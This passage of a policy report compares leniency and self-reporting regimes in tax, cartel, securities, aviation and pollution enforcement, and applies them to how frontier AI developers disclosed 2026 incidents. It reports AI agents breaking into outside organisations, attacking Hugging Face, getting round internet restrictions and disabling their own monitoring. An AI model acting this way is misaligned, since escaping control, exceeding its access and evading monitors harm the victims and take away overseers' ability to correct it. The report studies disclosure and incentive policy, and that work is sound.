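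The size of the increase is also uncertain. Langenmayr extrapolated the figures for 2006 to 2009 from two of the 16 German states. In a statement to the German parliament, Hechtner called the state of the data catastrophic and said nobody collected it uniformly across the country.

A wave of self-reports can overload the authority that receives them. German tax offices told Langenmayr they needed an average of about six and a half working days to assess each one. At that rate, the extra reports of 2010 would have taken about 540 staff-years. An AI authority with a few dozen technical staff could struggle with a much smaller wave, and victims would then wait longer for a warning.

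Four years later, German evaders did know in advance that the same protection would become more expensive on 1 January 2015. The Bavarian press release *SÖDER* (2014) announced the stricter rules on 7 November, about eight weeks before they took effect. According to Niedersächsisches Finanzministerium's *Selbstanzeigen / Steuerdaten-CDs* (2015), evaders had previously paid a 5% surcharge if the evaded tax exceeded €50,000. The new surcharge was 10% above €25,000, 15% above €100,000 and 20% above €1 million.

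The saving from reporting in time was modest for most people. Almost 90,000 self-reports brought in a little over €4 billion in back payments, or roughly €45,000 each, according to a speech published by Finanzverwaltung NRW (2014). Someone who had evaded that amount would have paid no surcharge if they reported in December, but €4,500 if they reported in January.

Lower Saxony's finance ministry, which published these rules, also published counts of self-reports. The state's tax offices received 1,206 in 2012, 2,862 in 2013 and 3,797 in 2014. They recorded another 875 in January 2015 and 246 in February. According to the ministry's *Zum Jahresanfang überraschend viele Selbstanzeigen* (2015), most of the January reports had probably arrived in December but weren't recorded until after the Christmas holidays. If February was a typical month, about 630 reports, twice the monthly average for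 2014, arrived just before the deadline but were left out of that year's count.

This looks like bunching, and the innocent explanation is weaker here than for a company, because most people with a secret Swiss account know about it without an internal investigation. But the deadline affected the timing of only some reports. The finance minister had expected a visible decline afterwards and was surprised not to see one. February's figure was 22% below the monthly average for 2014 but still about two and a half times the level before 2013.

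The hope of a better deal may also have delayed some reports. A treaty negotiated by Germany and Switzerland, which became public in 2011, would have let German account holders settle their past taxes with a single anonymous payment. The upper house of the German parliament rejected it in November 2012, and reports in Lower Saxony more than doubled the following year. The increase fits the models of expected amnesties, but it is weak evidence because the 2012 figure was no lower than the average for earlier years, and German states bought more bank data in 2012 and 2013.

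### An American window with a closing date

The United States temporarily offered leniency to people with undeclared foreign accounts as their risk of being caught rose. In July 2008 a federal judge allowed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to demand the names of American customers from the Swiss bank UBS, and in 2009 UBS agreed to hand over 4,450 names. From March to October 2009 the IRS let people with undeclared accounts avoid prosecution if they paid their back taxes and a penalty of 20% of what the accounts held. Those who didn't come forward risked a penalty of at least 50% of the balance for each deliberate failure to declare an account. People already under investigation couldn't join.

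*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2019) found in IRS records that the number of US residents declaring foreign accounts for the first time rose from about 40,000 a year to about 90,000 in 2009. Only about 15,000 of the additional 50,000 used the programme. The other 35,000 or so were "quiet" disclosers, who began to declare their accounts without admitting that they should have done so earlier.

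Some of these people may not have evaded tax. The publicity taught many taxpayers that they had to declare foreign accounts, and the IRS told those who had paid all their taxes to file the missing forms and stay out of the programme. To see whether this explained all of the increase, Johannesen and colleagues compared different kinds of account. First declarations rose by 200% among US residents with accounts in tax havens and by 65% among those without. For accounts in the Cayman Islands, they rose from about 300 to 4,500. They hardly changed among Americans living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold foreign accounts.

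The new disclosers' tax returns support the same conclusion. Even those outside the programme began to report more investment income in the year they first declared an account, while their other income did not rise. Not knowing about a form can't explain the increase, although some people may honestly not have known that they owed the tax.

The penalty probably explains why so many stayed out of the programme. The median participant's tax and interest came to about $16,000 and the median penalty was about $108,000, according to US Government Accountability Office figures that Langenmayr reproduces. Those who joined tended to have large accounts or Swiss ones, where the risk of prosecution was highest.

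Frontier developers could disclose quietly too. A developer that expected inspections could start reporting new incidents on time and say nothing about old ones. An authority might credit its safe-harbour clause for the rise in reports, although the developer had never used it. To notice this, the authority would have to compare the dates of the incidents with the date the clause took effect. It would be suspicious if a developer suddenly started reporting on time but disclosed no old incidents.

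The American figures are annual, so they don't show whether people waited until just before the window closed. They also don't separate the effect of the offer from that of the UBS case. A second window in 2011 drew about 18,000 people, although the penalty had risen to 25% of the accounts' value, and an open-ended programme followed in 2012 with a penalty of 27.5%. People who came forward in 2011 could have paid less in 2009. Either they had not taken the earlier threat seriously or their risk had grown since, and neither explanation suggests that they had planned their timing well.

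Langenmayr also tested whether the first window encouraged evasion. She compared Americans' deposits in offshore banking centres with those of a weighted mix of other countries, mainly Canada, whose deposits had followed the same path until the end of 2008. Both fell in 2009, but American deposits fell less, and the gap widened after the window closed. She concludes that Americans evaded more because they expected another chance to disclose, which can be true even if 50,000 others disclosed their accounts. But the test covers only one country during a financial crisis, and deposits measure evasion only indirectly.

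Her results also show that evidence of anticipation can be fragile. In an earlier draft, *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr 2014), American deposits began to pull ahead of those of the comparison countries in the last quarter of 2008. She attributed this to a newspaper report that November that the IRS was considering a disclosure programme. In the 2015 version, which used a different mix of comparison countries, American deposits still matched the mix in that quarter.

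### Whether cartel members wait

Competition authorities have offered leniency to companies for decades. The US Justice Department made its offer much more generous in August 1993. From then on, the first member to report a cartel before an investigation began escaped prosecution automatically, as did its cooperating employees. A company could still qualify after an investigation began if it was the first to apply and the department did not yet have enough evidence against it. By the department's account, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

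Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examined the cartels that the department exposed over 20 years. Discoveries jumped soon after 1993, which suggests that the new offer helped to detect cartels. They then fell below their old level, which suggests that there were fewer cartels to find because the offer also deterred companies from forming them. Miller used a model to estimate that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

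These estimates depend on inferring the number of hidden cartels from the ones that came to light, and they compare periods within a single country. They are still among the best evidence that companies respond to immunity, but they provide little evidence about strategic delay because Miller counted all discoveries, including those that didn't begin with a leniency application.

The European record is more informative about delay. Gärtner charts the months between a cartel's collapse and the first member's leniency application for 78 applications between 1996 and 2008, using data he collected with Jun Zhou. Applications also tended to come long after the EU had introduced or revised its leniency rules, so companies were not waiting only for better terms. Andreas Stephan argued in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* (2009) that many of the cartels exposed under the EU's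 first leniency programme had already failed or were already under investigation in the United States.

This suggests that many companies apply when the cartel no longer earns them anything or when an inquiry is near, but it doesn't prove that they planned the timing. A cartel's collapse may lead a new manager to read the old files, or an angry former partner to talk. An American investigation may first alert a company's head office to what its European sales staff had agreed. Without the date when senior managers found out, a deliberate delay looks the same as a late discovery.

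The American programme also had no time requirement for reporting until April 2022, when the Justice Department added a condition that a company must report promptly after discovering its part in a cartel. Before then, a company that waited two years after the discovery could still receive full immunity if nobody else had applied. The race between cartel members to apply first was supposed to make a time requirement unnecessary, but the European delays are a reason to doubt that it always did.

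The cartel evidence suggests that an AI developer may report incidents with a retired model more readily than incidents with a model it still sells. Because a developer seldom has a partner that might report first, a reporting deadline would matter more for AI than it did for cartels.

### What US prosecutors mean by "timely"

The US Justice Department also rewards companies that disclose bribery, fraud and other crimes. Its Criminal Division promised in May 2025 not to prosecute a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In 2026 the department issued its first such policy for all its divisions. Under the Criminal Division's policy, a company must report before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or a government investigation, and must prove that it reported within a "reasonably prompt" time after learning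 of the misconduct. If a whistleblower complains both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint.

Past cases give little idea of what "prompt" means. Gaskin (2026), in *What the Enforcement Record Says About ‘Timely’ Disclosure*, reviewed nearly two dozen cases from the past decade for a trade publication. Nine companies received credit for timely disclosure, but prosecutors gave a measurable period in only two cases. One company reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct and within hours of confirming it. In the other case, the board told the government within two weeks of learning of the problem. None of the documents included the starting point for measuring timeliness or the length of delay that would have disqualified the company from credit.

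The reasons for refusing credit were more specific and often concerned who reached the government first. The software company SAP lost the credit because journalists had already published allegations about it, though its quick cooperation after the press reports earned it a different reduction. A spirits company lost the credit because a former employee had copied the authorities into an email. These cases show cut-offs being applied, but they don't show deliberate delay, because Gaskin doesn't say what either company knew beforehand.

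Two other companies knew about misconduct and did not report it promptly. Panasonic Avionics investigated bribery allegations from a whistleblower and a civil lawsuit but, according to its settlement, "chose not to voluntarily report to the relevant authorities". It disclosed only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for documents. The chemicals company Albemarle confirmed misconduct in one country, waited more than nine months, and then reported it together with related conduct in three other countries. Prosecutors treated the disclosure about the first country as late and gave partial credit for the other three.

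Panasonic is the clearest example here of a company that knew about a violation and disclosed it only when an authority asked. Albemarle may have used the time before it disclosed to find out how far the problem went. An AI developer could face the same choice between reporting immediately and investigating first if one agent's escape suggested that others had escaped too. A law can avoid penalising thorough investigation by accepting a short first report and letting the company add to it later, as Moran's bill does.

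Walmart reported misconduct in Brazil, China and India before the government knew about it, but received no credit because the government was already investigating related conduct in Mexico. A company under investigation in one country has good reason to check its other subsidiaries, so disclosures that follow an inquiry may well be honest. If legislators treated AI developers the same way, a developer under investigation for one incident would get no credit for disclosing the next. Applying the cut-off to each incident separately would keep the incentive to disclose.

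Gaskin's sample can't show how often companies time their reports, because it leaves out companies that stayed silent and were never caught. Companies in the sample that missed the deadline paid an average of $140 million to $170 million in criminal penalties and surrendered profits. That average doesn't isolate the effect of reporting late, since their misconduct may also have been worse.

The lack of a definition reduces the value of the offer. If the developer in the freight-company case thinks there is a 60% chance that an authority will accept its report as timely, a promise to waive $800,000 is worth $480,000 to it. A fixed deadline would remove that doubt, but some companies would then wait until the last day to report.

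### Two SEC windows

The SEC has also run self-reporting programmes with published deadlines. In March 2014 it invited the banks that sell municipal bonds, and the cities and other public bodies that issue them, to report bond documents that falsely said the issuer had kept its earlier promises to inform investors. Banks had six months, and the SEC later gave issuers until 1 December. It capped each bank's penalty at $500,000, sought no penalty from issuers, and warned that those that didn't report could face harsher terms if caught later. Seventy-two banks, which together had about 96% of the market, eventually settled.

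Almost an entire industry therefore reported itself under one programme, although the banks settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The design helps to explain the high turnout, because each false statement involved both a bank and an issuer, and either could expose the other by reporting the bond. This is close to the race in Landeo and Spier's model, but between real companies that regularly did business with each other.

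Many of the banks had to search years of old bond documents to find out whether the statements in them were true, so the cluster of reports isn't evidence that the banks had been holding them back. In terms of the earlier table, these violations took a long time to discover, but the banks reported them within months of looking. The SEC's programme is therefore a large-scale example of the innocent explanation.

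In February 2018 the SEC gave investment advisers four months to report that they had put clients into needlessly expensive versions of funds without properly disclosing their own financial interest. Advisers that reported paid no fine but had to return the money. By March 2019 the SEC had settled with 79 of them, which returned more than $125 million to clients. The SEC had already brought cases over the same practice, so some of these firms may have recognised their problem earlier and waited for clearer terms, though the settlements don't show how many did.

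Both windows covered common violations that left records outside the company. An SEC official could read a bond document and check its claims. An AI authority has no such way to find an incident recorded only in a developer's logs, so the warning of worse penalties later would be less persuasive.

### Southwest Airlines

The FAA has a separate programme that waives fines for violations that airlines disclose themselves. To qualify, an airline must report the violation before the agency learns of it by other means, stop it immediately and put a lasting fix in place.

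On 15 March 2007 Southwest Airlines told its FAA maintenance inspector that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. It filed a formal disclosure four days later. The aircraft should have stayed on the ground until inspected, but Southwest kept flying them until 23 March. They made 1,451 flights in those nine days, and inspections then found cracks in several of the aircraft.

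The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated after two other FAA inspectors complained. His June 2008 report, *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs*, found that the maintenance inspector knew the aircraft were still flying and encouraged Southwest to use the disclosure programme, which would have spared it a penalty. The inspector general concluded that the FAA office had grown too close to the airline. The office had also accepted repeated disclosures of missed inspections without making sure Southwest fixed the underlying problem.

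| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Report before the agency learns by other means | Met: Southwest raised the matter itself |
| Stop the violation immediately | Failed: the aircraft flew for another eight days |
| Put a lasting fix in place | Failed: Southwest had disclosed similar lapses before |
| Agency checks that the airline met the conditions | Failed: the responsible inspector allowed the flights |

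There is no sign that Southwest delayed its report until a convenient date, and its timing was good by the usual measures. The failure came afterwards, when the disclosure protected the airline while the danger continued. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, a year after the disclosure and shortly before congressional hearings. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

We can't tell from one case how common such failures are, but frontier AI shares the features that made this one possible, including a small number of large companies, officials who deal with the same staff for years, and technical questions that outsiders find hard to judge. After the scandal, the inspector general recommended that a second official review each disclosure before the FAA accepted it. An AI authority could require the same review, along with proof, such as access records, that the developer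 has shut down the agent it reported.

### Conduct that follows a schedule

Studies of pollution provide better data on timing, because instruments can measure emissions when inspectors are absent. Many US air monitors for fine particles run only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite readings to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Monitoring days rotate through the week, so weekly routines can't explain a difference.

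Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger in areas at risk of exceeding federal limits. Local governments were also about 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials helped coordinate the reductions. The average effect is small, but the satellites measured pollution from every source, including many that nobody could shut off for a day, so the data can't show how much any one factory changed.

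In China, central government teams inspected groups of provinces in turn for environmental violations, usually staying about a month. Valerie Karplus and Mengying Wu compared sulphur dioxide readings from the chimneys of coal-fired power plants in provinces inspected at different times. Emissions fell while the inspectors were there and rose again after they left. The plants run the measuring equipment themselves, so false readings may account for some of the fall. Of the pollution studies, this one comes closest to studying an enforcement campaign, and it shows that the effect of one can fade quickly.

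Dutch coastguard aircraft detect illegal oil discharges in the North Sea by radar, but after dark the crew can't confirm by sight that a spot on the water is oil, which makes a conviction much harder. Ben Vollaard's *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2017) used data from surveillance flights between 1992 and 2011 and found that ships discharged more oil when it was dark. Because seven in the evening is light in June and dark in December, he could separate the effect of darkness from the daily routine on board.

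These studies and the experiment with fish sellers in Chile make it hard to argue that regulated companies ignore predictable gaps in enforcement. But none of them is evidence about confession. A power plant can cut its emissions for a month with little loss and without admitting anything, whereas a developer can't take back an incident report.

The pollution studies also show that an authority needs records that don't depend on the monitoring schedule to notice conduct that changes with it. Zou used satellite data recorded every day, whether or not the official monitors were running. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be continuous logs kept by a cloud provider or another outside party, because a developer couldn't alter them before an inspection.

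## How AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

No authority had promised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta immunity from penalties when they disclosed incidents in 2026. Their disclosures therefore show what developers admit without immunity, but there is no group of developers with immunity to compare them with. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

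### Who disclosed what, and when

The table lists the main incidents, roughly in the order they happened or became known. A dash means the date is unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the victim or an authority learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | – | – | 30 July, by Anthropic |
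| OpenAI's agents flood the software registry RubyGems | May | – | OpenAI did not report it | – |
| Google test incident | May | – | – | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI's agents access the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI | – |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told OpenAI; OpenAI notified EU authorities | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
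| Meta's models break into outside systems | – | – | – | August, by Meta |
| OpenAI's agents interact with websites of two US government agencies in unexpected ways | Summer | During a later review | – | Late September, by OpenAI |
| A further break-in by an Anthropic model | – | – | – | By 9 September, by Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent gets round internet restrictions during training | 20 September | 20–25 September | – | By 25 September, by OpenAI |
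| OpenAI's internal agents prove able to disable their monitoring | – | – | – | Early October, by OpenAI |
| Further Anthropic disclosure | – | – | – | October, by Anthropic |

The attack on Hugging Face has the clearest dates. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI announced this a day later, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That was fast, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's candour, because Hugging Face had already contacted OpenAI and made the attack public.

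The date of discovery is also in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed to open the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI's engineers saw and understood those signs, the company knew of a loss of control well before 20 July, but if nobody read the relevant logs, the company didn't know because its monitoring was poor. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

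In the Australian case, the developer informed the victim. OpenAI identified the June access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Victims can apparently go a long time without connecting even an intrusion into their own systems to an AI developer, so external incidents are less likely to become known than one would expect from the traces they leave.

OpenAI's other September disclosures concerned websites run by the SEC and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that these disclosures followed a review of unexpected behaviour by OpenAI's models. When the victim is a government body, a company that warns it also discloses the incident to the state.

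Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's longest delay from incident to disclosure was therefore about three months or more, and Google's was about four months. These dates don't show how much of either delay came before the developer knew about the incident.

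Other companies can also reveal a developer's incident. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions that in October the AI company Cohere said a model made by its competitor Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Companies that test or use each other's models can therefore raise the detection rate, but not for the unreleased models involved in some of the most serious incidents.

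*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. None of these was a mandatory report. Because developers may also have filed confidential reports with the authorities, the public record can't show how well the reporting laws are working, but it does show that the public could not rely on those laws to learn of incidents.

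### Which reports the law required

California's reporting duty apparently did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. GovAI says state officials held that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, which for a loss of control is death or bodily injury. By the same reading, most of the other incidents in the table would also fall below it, since nobody is known to have been hurt. A developer that kept them secret would not have risked California's penalty for failing to report, so that part of the fine for silence was zero in the reporting condition from the economic models.

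GovAI also says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. The law may not have required this, since a cautious company may report an event that only might count as a serious incident. The Commission also couldn't yet fine developers of general-purpose models when the attack happened in July, because that power began on 2 August. This is some evidence that a large developer will report to an authority that can't yet punish it, although the attack was already public by the time OpenAI identified its agents, and OpenAI would have struggled to explain not telling the EU.

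The Australian case is less clear. The access happened outside the EU and did no known physical harm, and New York's law was not yet in force. OpenAI may still have had duties under privacy or data-breach laws, which apply whether or not AI is involved. A coalition of state attorneys general similarly asserted that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws in the Hugging Face case, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Immunity under an AI statute would not cover violations of these laws unless legislators wrote it to.

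The two House bills would have treated the cases very differently. If OpenAI first had reason to believe on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 23 July, and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have required one by 27 July. OpenAI was ready to make a public announcement on 21 July, so it could have met either deadline.

Moran's seven-day deadline for reporting the Australian access would have fallen between 8 August and 7 September, depending on when in August OpenAI identified it. If OpenAI had reported the access to the Secretary of Commerce on the day it told Australia, the report would have been 3 to 33 days late, with a maximum penalty of $6 million to $66 million. This is therefore the incident in which a reporting deadline might have changed OpenAI's behaviour, and it is also the one that nobody else had publicised.

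### The investigations

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company that they "intend to take decisive action to protect our citizens" (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI could therefore foresee enforcement from that day at the latest. The attorneys general drew on public reporting, including OpenAI's own description of the test.

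California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". It also notes that when Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring the year before, he obtained a binding agreement with security commitments. That agreement gave him leverage over OpenAI that no clause in a reporting law would have removed.

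At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI. Its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes an inquiry that had expanded from the Hugging Face incident to others involving OpenAI. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. An Australian inquiry followed the disclosure about Medicare.

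A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, that disclosure can't have caused the probe, although later disclosures may have given the commission more to examine.

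For a developer deciding whether to report an incident, these investigations are among the remaining drawbacks. By October, several state attorneys general had become involved in an incident that OpenAI announced in July. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about Hugging Face, so most of that legal trouble comes from the attack itself, not the decision to disclose it. What happened after the Australian notice is a better measure of the risk of volunteering a hidden incident. That incident might otherwise have stayed secret, and it became part of California's case.

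### What California's lawsuit rests on

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Reuters calls the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Neither claim is for failing to file a report under SB 53, so a clause that waived only SB 53 penalties would not have prevented the lawsuit. OpenAI disputes the state's account, and no court has tested the allegations.

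California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users. Even so, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might cost it more than the penalties, and immunity from fines would not remove that risk.

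The complaint draws on information OpenAI gave the state during the investigation, evidence from Hugging Face and other third parties, and material OpenAI chose to publish, including the early October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. According to the Associated Press, the state also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer might conclude that even publishing general safety research can be used against it, and a protection limited to incident reports would not address that concern.

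The complaint says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its introduction does not say whether OpenAI volunteered the figure or gave it in answer to a subpoena. The complaint separately criticizes OpenAI for answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may therefore have given the figure in a meeting or a letter while investigators were pressing it for more information. If so, "voluntary" would be a poor description of the disclosure, even if no subpoena required it.

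NPR notes that the number exceeds both what OpenAI has disclosed publicly and what outside researchers have found. International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not separately confirmed attacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might also count as a loss of control. The number therefore doesn't show that OpenAI concealed dozens of cyberattacks. Still, the difference between the number and what was publicly known is the best available sign of how much a developer can know that nobody else does.

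Moran's bill would restrict how state governments can use information that a developer submits under it. The table shows how that restriction would have applied to the main kinds of evidence in the complaint if the bill had been in force throughout 2026 and had covered OpenAI.

| Evidence | How California got it | Would the bill have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | From the victim's and OpenAI's public statements | No |
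| Incidents found by third parties | From their publications | No |
| OpenAI's blog posts and research reports | From OpenAI's own publications | No, because they are not reports filed under the bill |
| OpenAI's earlier promises about safe testing | From public statements | No |
| Messages from OpenAI to victims | By subpoena | No |
| Messages from OpenAI to the Secretary of Commerce, had there been any | By subpoena | Probably yes |
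| The figure of more than 80 incidents | From OpenAI, in an unclear setting | Only if it came from reports filed under the bill |

The restriction would therefore have changed little about the Hugging Face part of the case. It might have mattered more for the 80 incidents. Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to report many of them to the Secretary within seven days. If California had learned of them only because somebody passed on those reports, OpenAI could have argued that the state was using protected information. But California could still have asked the company directly how often it had lost control of its agents, and the bill would not have protected the answer.

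The bill might also have led OpenAI to publish less. California could quote the company's blog posts but not a confidential report to the Secretary, so a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI to file the report and say less publicly. Investigators would then have had less public information, and other developers and potential victims would have known less unless the Secretary warned them.

### What other developers may learn from it

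OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the company's response extensive and transparent. OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

California, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, OpenAI also made any incidents it hid less likely to come out.

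Other developers who believe OpenAI's account would conclude that they should publish less, because the company that published the most about its incidents was the first that a state sued over them. If they believe California that OpenAI made its trouble worse by answering questions with blog posts, they would conclude that they should answer more fully. The complaint supports both readings, because California uses OpenAI's disclosures as evidence and also faults the company for not disclosing more.

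OpenAI's claim that the state singled it out is hard to assess. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, so the state may have begun with what it considered the worst case.

If Anthropic, Google and Meta disclose fewer incidents in the six months after 16 November than in the six months before, the lawsuit could have made them less candid, but better containment would also reduce the number. The evidence would be stronger if developers disclosed a smaller share of incidents themselves while outsiders found as many as before.

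### Did developers choose their moment?

The disclosures of September fall between several events that could have given developers a reason to come forward.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosures and notices | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | | State attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| By 6 September | | California's investigation becomes public |
| By 9 September | Anthropic discloses a further break-in | |
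| 10 September | OpenAI tells Australia about Medicare | |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents | |
| By 25 September | OpenAI discloses the contacts with government websites and the training incident of 20 September | |
| 29 September | | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 29 or 30 September | | California serves its subpoena |
| 30 September | | An official confirms the Federal Trade Commission's probe |
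| Early October | OpenAI discloses that agents could disable their monitoring | |

OpenAI's disclosures could be cited as evidence of strategic timing. The company had known about the Australian access since August, and it told the government within days of California's investigation becoming public. It disclosed more just before the subpoena. A company that expects investigators to demand its records benefits from describing the incidents in its own words first, and can later say it volunteered them.

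Being close to an enforcement date is weak evidence of strategic timing, though, because there were so many such dates. In September, 22 of the 30 days fell within a week of the news of California's investigation, the accord, the subpoena or the confirmation of the federal probe. A developer that picked a day that month at random would have had a 73% chance of looking strategic. Anthropic's July disclosure came three days before the Commission gained its power to fine developers and nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The date alone can't show which event, if either, influenced the timing.

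OpenAI also had a weaker motive than the German tax evaders who reported just before their surcharge rose, since no law offered it leniency that would end with the subpoena. Its possible gains were better publicity and some goodwill from investigators. If it was reacting to enforcement, the letter of 4 August had already given it a reason to hurry, yet it waited until 10 September to tell Australia. Enforcement by American states would be an odd reason to choose when to notify a foreign government.

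OpenAI's explanation is that it searched old records. It told CBS News that after the Hugging Face incident it had continued a broader review of its models' activity, notified the organisations affected and published its findings. If so, incidents should have taken a long time to discover but little time to report once discovered. The Australian case fits the slow discovery, because one to three months passed between the access in June and its identification in August. It fits the quick reporting less well, because OpenAI took a further 10 to 40 days to tell the government. OpenAI has admitted that it was slow, which may explain that delay, but a company can be slow for different reasons, such as overworked lawyers or executives who are in no hurry.

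Two other intervals can be compared with the Australian one. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying it, and disclosed the training incident of 20 September within five days of when it happened. The delay was longest where no outsider had publicised the incident, which fits the suspicion that OpenAI moved fastest when it had little choice. However, the training incident came after OpenAI had published its framework. Reuters reports that the company promised in it to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". A better process could also have shortened the delay. Three intervals are too few to choose between these explanations.

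Press exposure and outside research explain some disclosures better than candour or clever timing. Reuters reports that some developers came forward only after independent researchers had found the incident. Google confirmed its May incident, which suggests that someone else had raised it first, though Google may have been planning to disclose it anyway. In such cases the chance of detection was already nearly 100%, so the disclosure shows neither candour nor clever timing.

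A rival's disclosure could lead another developer to disclose for two reasons. First, it may contain a useful warning. After OpenAI's announcement, any developer that tested agents in a similar way had good reason to check its own logs, and Anthropic's disclosure nine days later is compatible with a quick search. Second, it may make reporting less damaging, because an admission attracts less attention when a larger competitor has just made a worse one. Under the waiting rule, a developer that had been holding back a report would then release it. Only the second reason is strategic, but outsiders can't tell which one led to a disclosure.

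The early October disclosure is harder to explain as a response to exposure. When agents disable monitoring inside their developer's own systems, there is no victim to complain, and the economic models predict that companies will keep such incidents to themselves. OpenAI disclosed this one without a promise of immunity. But by then it had received a subpoena about its incidents, so it may have expected the state to find out. Disclosure of an internal incident by a company that nobody was investigating would be stronger evidence of candour.

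### The dates that would settle it

Developers hold the records that could tell these explanations apart. The most useful would be the dates of six events for each incident:

- the first automated alert
- the first message in which an employee recognised what had happened
- the day the company's lawyers heard of it
- the first draft of a notice
- the first question from a journalist, researcher or investigator
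- the day the company sent the notice

| Explanation | What these dates would show |
|---|---|
| The company waited for a convenient moment | A finished draft lies unsent for weeks and goes out after a product launch or just before an expected subpoena |
| It searched old logs | Employees first recognise the incident when the review reaches that month's logs, and the notice follows at the usual speed |
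| It was slow | The draft keeps moving between teams, with no pause linked to an outside event |
| A journalist or researcher found out | The outside question comes before the first draft |
| A rival's disclosure served as a warning | The search begins within days of the rival's announcement |
| A rival's disclosure provided cover | The draft is older than the rival's announcement and goes out soon after it |

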